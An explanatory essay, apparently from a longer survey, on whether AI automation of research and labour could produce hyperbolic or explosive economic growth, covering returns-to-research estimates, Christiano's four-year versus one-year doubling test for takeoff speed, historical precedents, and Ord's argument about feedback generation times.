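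The limit disappears if the elasticity is 1 or more, and the evidence on whether it is above or below 1 is mixed. Nordhaus can't distinguish the elasticity between capital and labour from 1. He finds values above 1 between information capital and other inputs, though the value for equipment since 2000 may be below 1. The evidence from consumer spending points more towards a bottleneck. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their budget share, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

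The bottleneck also shrinks as AI learns new tasks. With fixed proportions, if AI takes over 3% of the remaining tasks each year, measured by cost, output grows by about 3% a year indefinitely, so continual automation can produce the steady growth that economists are used to. If AI instead takes over 2% of the original tasks each year, none are left after fifty years. Output doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5, and so on, along a hyperbola with B equal to 1. The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first few years, but they differ in whether AI eventually takes over the last tasks. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft crew, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, and going from one to none removes the limit altogether.

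## The view that AI would restart the acceleration

If AI could replace every human worker, firms could produce labour much as they now produce machines. Extra output could then pay for more workers, as it did before the demographic transition, but the new workers would be computers and the software that runs on them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes such an economy, where AI labour accumulates through investment.

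### Capital that does the work of people

An economy with a fixed number of workers gains less and less from each extra machine, because it runs out of people to operate them. Without new technology, its growth fades to nothing. Now suppose that the machines need no operators. Twice as much capital then produces twice as much output:

Y = a × K

where K is the capital stock and a is the yearly output from each unit of it. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at a rate of 0.25 × a − 0.05. With a at one third, that is 3.3% a year. The economy can keep growing at this rate forever with a constant population and no inventions at all.

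Growth doesn't speed up unless *a* rises. Capital grows by 11.7% a year when *a* is two thirds and by 28.3% when *a* is four thirds. If inventions raised *a* by 1% a year, output growth would start at 4.3% and take about 140 years to pass 30%. Very cheap AI workers could shorten that time by raising *a* at once. Even so, output would never become infinite on a particular date, for the same reason as in Nordhaus's simulation. That would require inventions to come faster as the economy grows, so the argument has to include research.

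### Research done by software

Let A be the quality of AI software, C the amount of computing hardware, and L the amount of research labour, all of it now supplied by AI. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so

L = C × A

These researchers improve software according to the equation that semi-endogenous growth theory uses for technology in general:

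dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ and β have the same meanings as before. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If hardware stays fixed, this is the growth law of a hyperbola with an acceleration exponent B of λ − β. Each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up easy discoveries, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the first effect is larger and the equation has a blow-up date. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research and the workforce keeps growing.

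Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine able to design better machines need not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would unquestionably set one off.

The equation L = C × A is partly an assumption. GovAI argues that if better software makes a given AI system cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion. If better software instead makes AI more capable for the same training cost, the company gets smarter researchers rather than more of them, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. GovAI assumes proportionality in this case too, but calls the assumption potentially questionable.

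The workforce of AI researchers would be large from the start. GovAI estimates that OpenAI could generate around 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day's worth of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of human ones. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

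### The case for explosive growth in 2021

Tom Davidson set out the general argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about a 50% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year by 2050, and an 80% chance by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss these estimates, which would have to be wrong if growth of 3% a year until 2100 were close to certain. He compared the long-run data with growth models and expert forecasts, then considered the objections to growth above 30%.

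In his account, the demographic transition broke the old loop around 1880 in the richest countries, where growth in output per person then settled at about 2% a year. AI that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop. He found that growth becomes explosive in a wide range of models if capital can replace labour well enough, including models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century.

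Davidson also found steady growth surprisingly hard to explain. In most models that try to explain where growth ultimately comes from, it stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, as with r = 1 in the software equation. With a slightly different value, growth either keeps accelerating or slows toward zero. Semi-endogenous theory avoids this coincidence by assuming that population grows exponentially, and Davidson gave it about a 75% chance of explaining recent growth. But the theory also implies slower growth this century, unless the supply of researchers grows by some means other than population growth.

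Expert forecasts were the strongest evidence against Davidson's view. In the fullest survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, had seen growth figures only for the twentieth century, and had not been asked about explosive growth. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible. He was replying to people who ruled out explosive growth, and he gave no particular doubling time.

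Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In favour, they cite the increasing returns that AI labour would restore, how quickly companies could add to that labour, and the jump in output if automation happened quickly. They also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think high confidence is unwarranted.

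### Estimates of the returns ratio

Neither review had a good estimate of r for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the available data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The figures GovAI uses come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published later that year by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

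Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared software improvements with growth in research labour, which they measured by the number of people who had published papers in the field. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. GovAI's values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β are averages over the three fields and give a returns ratio of 1.39.

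The 90% ranges for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, much wider than the spread of the central estimates. In two of the fields, the data are therefore compatible with progress that slows down after full automation. The next table shows how this uncertainty affects GovAI's forecast of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months. It keeps β at 1.01 and uses 4.5 months for the first doubling of software quality.

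| Returns ratio r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.54 | never | – |
| 0.73 | 1.21 | never | – |
| 1.07 | 0.95 | 86 | over 200 trillion-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 31 | 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 9 | 13-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve without limit. GovAI accepts that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away these are. If software could improve only a thousandfold before r dropped, progress with an r of 1.2 would peak at about four times today's speed. With an r of 1.9, it would reach ten times today's speed long before the limit mattered. So an r just above 1 might produce a blow-up in the equation but only a modest acceleration in practice.

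Even an exact value of r would not determine the date. The exponent B is λ − β, so halving both λ and β halves B but leaves r unchanged. With λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505, the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months instead of 17. During steady progress, the growth rates of software and research effort determine only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values.

There is also reason to doubt a λ as high as 1.40. With that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, even though GovAI notes that extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. Taken literally, going from thousands of researchers to millions would make progress about 16,000 times faster on the first day of full automation. GovAI's calculation leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace, and GovAI warns that the equation may fail for very large amounts of research labour. Economists have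 tested such equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year.

Other errors could push the estimate either way. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some software improvements only work well in very large models. Some gains attributed to researchers may therefore have come from hardware, in which case r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Counting authors could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whose work contributed.

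Hardware may be the most serious problem, because researchers need it to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in research and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and a returns ratio of 1.39 falls to 0.46. GovAI reports mixed evidence on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion, but the constraint is much weaker if small experiments are enough.

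Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions behind the whole debate "shakier than most people realize" and want experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would directly test whether one can replace the other, but they acknowledge that it would be expensive.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

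A returns ratio below 1 in software would not rule out an explosion if other kinds of research were part of the feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which advances in one make research in the others more productive. For example, better AI helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

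Suppose there are two sectors, software and hardware, and each has an exponent of 0.7 on its own technology:

dX/dt = X^0.7

On its own, each sector slows down, because its growth rate is proportional to X^(−0.3). Now let each also benefit from the other's technology with an exponent of 0.4. If both start at the same level, they grow according to

dX/dt = X^0.7 × X^0.4 = X^1.1

The total exponent is now above 1, so both sectors grow hyperbolically with B = 0.1. Each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. With a weaker connection of 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and both sectors would still slow down.

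For any number of sectors, Davidson and colleagues put such exponents in a table, with a row and a column for each technology or other input that builds up. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, exceeds 1. In the two-sector example it is 1.1. They call growth "explosive" when it is superexponential, so their condition does not determine whether growth ever passes 30%.

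They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this, provided that automation advances fast enough. Many people would expect an explosion to require robots in most workplaces, far more automation than the 5% assumed here. But the result depends on software research being fully automated at the start of the six years. Improved software can be put to use almost at once, while new chips take years to manufacture and the factories take years to build. Ord objects that reaching a singularity by a finite date requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero.

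In this model, the singularity applies to both automated research labour and economic output, but world output need not double very quickly for much of the six years. A simpler example shows why. Suppose AI labour follows a hyperbola with B at 0.39 that reaches infinity after six years. Suppose also that output grows by 3% a year for other reasons, plus 0.05% for every 1% increase in AI labour, roughly as expected if AI labour accounted for 5% of production costs.

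| Years from the start | AI labour (start = 1) | Output growth per year | Output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 7% | 120 |
| 5 | 99 | 16% | 146 |
| 5.5 | 585 | 29% | 162 |
| 5.9 | 36,000 | 131% | 202 |

Output first doubles after almost 5.9 years, and every later doubling happens in the last six weeks. Growth passes 30% only half a year before the singularity, when AI labour has already increased several hundredfold. This calculation leaves out the extra research funding that higher output would provide, so Davidson and colleagues' own path for output will differ. It still shows that AI labour and output can have the same blow-up date but completely different doubling times before then. Nearly all the explosive growth in output also comes at the end, where the equation is least reliable.

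### How strong the feedback is now

All these results assume that AI does at least all the research on AI software, which it does not yet do. According to GovAI, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback while people are still involved. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stopped growing.

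Their calculation follows a doubling of software efficiency through one cycle of the feedback loop. More efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, which improves the software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past models trained with twice as much computing power have scored about 4.5 points higher, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

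They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. The loop is then strong enough only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort for each point.

Progress so far seems to fall short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounding gain of 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

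A loop of this strength can still make progress much faster. If outside inputs improve software by 1%, the help from AI adds another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But progress would stop accelerating if the outside inputs stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research, using a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and the effects die away if it is below 1. AI could progress rapidly with a number below 1, or pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, so the speed of recent progress is a poor guide to whether the number is above 1.

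The conclusion also depends on how fast software is improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates. In the table, research effort triples every year, as in their calculation.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
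| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would be enough. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate would be about 17% a point (continuous, like the thresholds in the table), which is above the threshold in every row except the first. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect has been growing.

Other uncertainties point the opposite way. If staff account for a third of research costs, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%, or 3% a point. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold, which would mean lower returns. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. On balance, the evidence suggests that the feedback is still too weak, but reasonable changes to the inputs could reverse that conclusion. Two of the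 paper's contributors describe the calibration as very loose in a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

### From the returns ratio to a doubling time for world output

Even if r were known to be well above 1, a forecast of gross world product would still need several other numbers. The table draws mainly on Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence.

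| What the forecast needs | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Measured, but estimates for the best models run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| Growth in research staff | Company headcounts, up two- to threefold a year |
| Growth in computing power | Total chip capacity, up about 3.3-fold a year |
| Spending on AI research labour | No figures for its share of research budgets |
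| Whether AI labour can replace experiments | One attempt to measure it, inconclusive |
| Software quality and AI research labour rise in proportion | Assumed |
| r stays above 1 as software improves | Assumed, though it must eventually fail |
| Response of world output to better AI | Little direct evidence |

The final row connects the hyperbola to real output, and r contains no information about it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve software from the broad ones that raise output. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones lag, because companies can quickly check whether a program runs faster but get slower and less reliable feedback on work in less predictable settings. In their model, software improvement can then accelerate without economic output accelerating. Including the money that flows from output back into AI could strengthen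 the loop, but it would require estimating five more quantities.

A rough calculation shows how much that last row matters. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years, or about 0.27 percentage points a year. The calculation assumes that AI contributes the same 0.27 points to world growth of 3%, and that AI progress then becomes ten times faster, as in GovAI's scenario. If output responds to AI as weakly as before, AI's contribution rises to 2.7 points, growth reaches 5.4%, and world output doubles in about 13 years instead of 23.

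But an AI system that could do all AI research could probably do much other work too, and output might respond far more strongly to further improvements. If the response also became ten times stronger, with the returns ratio unchanged, growth would be about 29% and output would double in 2.7 years.

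## Continuous and discontinuous trajectories as sequences of doublings

World output now takes more than twenty years to double, and in the most extreme AI scenarios it ends up doubling in a year or less. The economy might get there gradually, with one doubling taking a decade, the next five years and the next two, or it might skip most of those stages. Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, turned this difference into a test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is the transition from AI with little effect on the world to AI with an overwhelming effect. He calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

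This is an unusual meaning of "slow", since output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) contrasts this meaning with Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have almost as big an impact as AGI itself. So weaker systems should transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. He thinks this argument has a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

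He gives the same kind of answer to most proposed causes of a sudden leap. If AGI can improve itself, a worse system will first improve itself more slowly. If businesses can put AGI to work much faster than ordinary software, they will be able to put systems between the two to work at an intermediate speed. If the leap comes from making a trained model bigger, someone will have trained a smaller one first.

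The objection Christiano takes most seriously is based on chimpanzees. Their brains are similar to human brains, but they have no industry, so a chimp-like AI might be nearly worthless until a small improvement made it enormously valuable. He replies that evolution never selected chimps for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies will try to make every system useful.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers Eliezer Yudkowsky's long dispute with Christiano. Yudkowsky thinks the chimps show that a small change in the design of an intelligence can open up many abilities at once, so a system with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the impact. He also doubts that weaker AI could get past regulators and reluctant institutions quickly enough to double the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval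 takes most of the time. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether weaker systems will have time to spread before stronger ones arrive.

### What "before" has to mean

The test can rule something out only if "before" means that the four-year interval ends before the one-year interval begins, which is how AI Impacts reads it. If the four-year interval only had to end before the one-year interval ends, any steadily rising economy would pass. In such an economy, output is lower three years before the first one-year doubling begins than when it begins, so output more than doubles over the four years ending with that doubling. Some four-year interval ending slightly earlier would therefore already contain a doubling.

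On a hyperbola, whether this happens depends only on the acceleration exponent B. Each doubling takes a share 1 − 2^(−B) of the time left before the blow-up date, so a doubling that takes n years begins with n/(1 − 2^(−B)) years left and ends with n/(2^B − 1) years left.

The four-year doubling therefore ends with 4/(2^B − 1) years left. The one-year doubling ends with 1/(2^B − 1) years left and begins a year earlier, with 2^B/(2^B − 1) left. The four-year doubling ends first, or at the same moment, if

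4 ≥ 2^B

so the economy passes whenever B is 2 or less. There is also a quick way to see this. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes 2^B times as long as the next one, so the doubling just before the one-year doubling takes 2^B years. If that is four years or less, the economy has already completed a doubling that was fast enough.

| B | Four-year doubling ends (years before blow-up) | One-year doubling begins (years before blow-up) | Gap between them (years) |
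|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.22 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | they overlap by 0.6 |

On Roodman's line, with B at 0.55 and a blow-up in 2047, the four-year doubling would run from 2034 to 2038 and the one-year doubling would begin late in 2043. The number of years cancels out of the condition, so a hyperbola that has a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling also has an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

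A hyperbola fails the test for a slow takeoff only if its growth rate more than quadruples each time output doubles. None of the exponents that Kremer or Roodman estimated implies an increase that large, not even Roodman's 1.70 for output per person. Anyone who expects the economy to follow one of the fitted hyperbolas throughout should therefore expect a slow takeoff. The economy would fail the test only if it left its old path late and joined a much steeper one.

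### An economy that joins the fast curve late

Suppose an old sector grows by 3% a year, and a fully automated sector starts at a millionth of its size and doubles every eight months. Total output is the sum of the two. Let R be the size of the automated sector relative to the old one. Over the next year the old sector grows 1.03-fold and the automated one 2.83-fold, so total output doubles if

1.03 + 2.83R = 2 + 2R

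The solution is R = 1.17, so the first one-year doubling begins once the automated sector is 17% larger than the old one.

Over four years, the old sector grows 1.126-fold and the automated sector 64-fold. At these rates R, the ratio of automated to old output, is 0.014 when the first four-year doubling of total output begins and 0.80 when it ends. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half months later, when R reaches 1.17, so the economy passes the test.

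If the automated sector doubles every six months instead, the one-year doubling begins when R is only 0.49. The four-year doubling ends about four months later, when R is 0.78, so the economy fails to complete it before the one-year doubling begins.

| Automated sector doubles every | R when the four-year doubling ends | R when the one-year doubling begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.84 | 3.26 | passes by 20 months |
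| 8 months | 0.80 | 1.17 | passes by 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.49 | fails by 4 months |
| 3 months | 0.78 | 0.07 | fails by 11 months |

The dividing line is a doubling time of about seven months. All four paths are smooth, since neither sector ever jumps or changes its growth rate, so an economy can fail the test without a discontinuity. If output did double overnight, the one-year interval ending that night would have begun twelve months earlier, and the economy would fail by a full year. The margin is therefore a better indicator of how sudden a takeoff was than the pass-or-fail result, although even a margin of eleven months is compatible with smooth growth.

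The eight-month and six-month cases would feel similar to people living through them. Starting four years before the automated sector catches up with the old one, total output grows by 6%, 11%, 24%, 51% and 93% in successive years in the eight-month case, which passes. In the six-month case, which fails, it grows by 4%, 8%, 21%, 64% and 152%. Christiano expects AI strong enough for growth of about 50% to arrive years before AI strong enough for 100%. The gap is shorter than that in both cases, so a trajectory can pass and still be less gradual than he expects.

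Checking only consecutive doublings can also give the wrong answer. In the eight-month case, the first three doublings counted from the start take 12.7, 1.5 and 0.9 years. None of these is a four-year doubling, but output does double between year 9.5 and year 13.5, before the one-year doubling begins in year 13.8. Applying the test properly means trying every possible starting date.

SDM (2020), in *Modelling continuous progress*, takes a different approach, in which AI contributes to its own improvement. In this model, outside researchers push AI capability forward with constant effort c, and the AI adds some share f of its own capability I:

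dI/dt = (c + f × I) × I

Capability grows exponentially while f is 0 and hyperbolically once f is 1. In Bostrom's earlier version of the model, f jumps from 0 to 1 when AGI arrives. SDM, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, instead has f rise along an S-curve, and calls progress discontinuous when capability or its rate of change jumps.

SDM then rescaled the model so that its initial doubling time matched the world economy's 23 years. Successive doublings took about 9, 4 and 1 years when f rose gradually, compared with 23, 23 and about 1 when it rose suddenly. Growth also began to accelerate earlier in the gradual version, which fits Christiano's view that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner.

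These numbers are only illustrative. SDM calls applying them to the real economy an "irresponsible assumption", and they come from the second set of parameters tried. In further simulations for *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a very gradual rise in f was not enough by itself to meet Christiano's test. The result also depended on how strongly AI could improve itself afterwards.

### Whether it has happened before

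AI Impacts looked for past cases in which gross world product doubled in n years without having already completed a doubling in 4n years or less. A fast takeoff would be another such case, with n equal to 1. The researchers checked each date in a series from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on DeLong.

They found two cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without any earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. They are less sure about this earlier case because the records are sparse, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. Both cases fall in the period when farming began and spread.

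The years after 1300 are nearly a third case. Output doubled within 300 years, and it had not doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1300. But the case doesn't count, because output had doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output had also shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery, which can look like a takeoff.

The case from 4000 to 3000 BC only narrowly qualifies as a precedent. In DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), output in 4000 BC is 1.79 times its level in 8000 BC. If the figure for 4000 BC were 12% higher, output would have doubled in those 4,000 years and the case would no longer qualify. DeLong also gives a version that holds income per person constant before 1500, in which the figure would have to be 30% higher. Either error would be small for data this old, since even the population estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by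 a factor of two.

DeLong also notes that one source puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual estimate. The precedent would then be earlier but would still exist, because the population would have risen about ninefold in the three millennia after 8000 BC. The AI Impacts search also has a problem, since the spreadsheet behind it was temporarily wrong, according to a May 2020 note.

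Christiano had chosen the ratio of four to one partly because he thought it would exceed any plausible historical precedent. When told of the AI Impacts result, he accepted that he had been wrong, but said he was sceptical of the figures and expected later revisions to make the early accelerations less abrupt. The two cases show at most that such a change is possible. In both, n was at least a thousand years, so a new way of producing food had many generations to spread. If n were one year, new technology would have to spread through the economy within months.

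In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses DeLong's figures, without their adjustment for new kinds of goods, to list the doublings of world output since the year 0. They took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the next had already taken more than 20 when he wrote. The sharpest drop, from 600 years to 200, is only a factor of three. Judged by how sharply doubling times fell, the industrial takeoff was slow, even though most economic historians regard it as a break with the past. In Hanson's fitted growth modes, described earlier, the arrival of farming was likewise much more abrupt than that of industry.

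Christiano also sketches how the list might continue, with doublings that take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. Each takes about half as long as the one before, as on a hyperbola with B equal to 1, so the sequence passes his test. He was much less sure of the timing, and said he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

### When gradual progress looks sudden in output

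The two-sector calculation quantifies an objection in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. If AI is a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, it will hardly affect total output until it is close to transforming the world. Technology could then advance gradually while GDP appears to take off suddenly. On this view, it is hard to draw a plausible curve in which a four-year doubling is followed by a one-year doubling.

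Christiano replied that the answer depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when the two are equal, because AI output then grows from 100% to 300% of human output and total output grows from 200% to 400%. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which by itself doubled the economy. Tripling is therefore the borderline. The 3% growth of the old sector in the earlier example raises it to about 3.2-fold. Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that, though he was writing when it was worth only billions of dollars a year.

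He expects the real economy to take off more slowly than this model implies, mainly because people and AI complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, a programmer who uses AI to write routine code may get more done than the two would separately. In that case, AI raises total output well before it could match the human economy by itself.

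Even modest complementarity can reverse the result of the test. Hanson's formula for joining two growth modes, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), can also combine human output x with AI output y. When a is 1, the formula is a simple sum, so AI output equal to 1% of human output raises the total by 1%. When a is 0.5, the same AI output raises the total by 21%, although the two can still replace each other fairly easily (the elasticity of substitution is 2). If AI output doubles every six months and human output grows by 3% a year, the economy fails the test by four months with a at 1 but passes by about eleven months with a at 0.5.

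One commenter agreed that the answer depends entirely on this point but thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, and said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about that. Christiano saw some merit in the idea that full automation has big advantages over mixed teams of people and machines, which would make complementarity low. He still gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of complementarity, in which AI can do short tasks but still needs people for long ones, would be enough to ensure a clearly slow takeoff.

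Other things could also slow AI output, including the limited computing power for research discussed earlier. Part of AI's recent growth comes from rapid increases in investment, which are harder to sustain once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some considerations point towards a faster takeoff. A large share of AI systems might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably once that labour matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched that of the billions in the human economy. An extra AI system also adds very little economic value at present but should add more as the systems improve, so the value of AI output could grow faster than the number of systems.

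For these reasons, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt change, and that figure had been falling. He now thinks his test is almost as likely to fail as not, but he remains confident that progress will be gradual.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson measures takeoff by what AI can do instead of by output. He estimates the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and a 25% chance that it takes less than one. The chance of less than three years drops to 30% if the period starts when AI could do 20% of AI research,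 because he expects AI research to be automated earlier than most other work. If going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them took three years, any four-year doubling of output that ended before full automation would have to begin before AI reached the 20% threshold.

Public forecasters are also divided. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a forecasting question that uses Christiano's exact wording, stood at 57% with 221 forecasters. A similar question about an eight-year doubling before a two-year one stood at 61%, with only 45. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks whether output will double within any four-year interval before 2050, which forecasters gave a 43% chance. That 43% includes fast takeoffs as well as slow ones, because a year in which output doubles always lies inside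 a four-year interval in which it at least doubles. The chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 therefore can't be as high as 57%, and the 57% makes sense only as a forecast of which doubling would come first if growth ever became that fast.

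## Whether delays and separate steps remove the finite date

All the hyperbolas above assume that feedback acts instantly. As soon as the economy or the AI system is slightly larger, it grows slightly faster, and the extra growth speeds it up again. In practice, someone has to build the factory or train the new model before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time one such loop takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that whether there is a finite date depends mainly on how fast this time shrinks.

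### The same growth law in rounds

Take a hyperbola with an acceleration exponent of 1:

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 1 and time runs in years, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven, and infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that feedback works in rounds of one year. A stays constant during each round and then gains everything it earned at that speed:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

The table compares the two and adds a version with ten rounds a year, each of which adds a tenth of A².

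| Years | Continuous feedback | Ten rounds a year | One round a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | – | 16,000 | 2 |
| 2 | – | a number with 104 digits | 6 |
| 3 | – | a number with about 105,000 digits | 42 |

With one round a year, A reaches 1,806 after four years and 3.3 million after five. A never reaches infinity in either version with rounds, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Shorter rounds bring the curve closer to the hyperbola, but A stays finite as long as their length is fixed.

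Roodman's example of an economy that invests in four inputs follows the same rule, where each round is a generation. Each input grew from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and output stayed finite. If the inputs had fed back continuously, output would have become infinite at the end of the first generation.

### What a finite date requires

Ord lets the length of the rounds vary and proves that a blow-up date exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Second, the gains must add up without limit.

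No single round can take A to infinity, so A needs infinitely many rounds, and they fit before a given date only if their lengths have a finite sum. If they do fit, and their gains raise A without bound, then A passes every level before that date.

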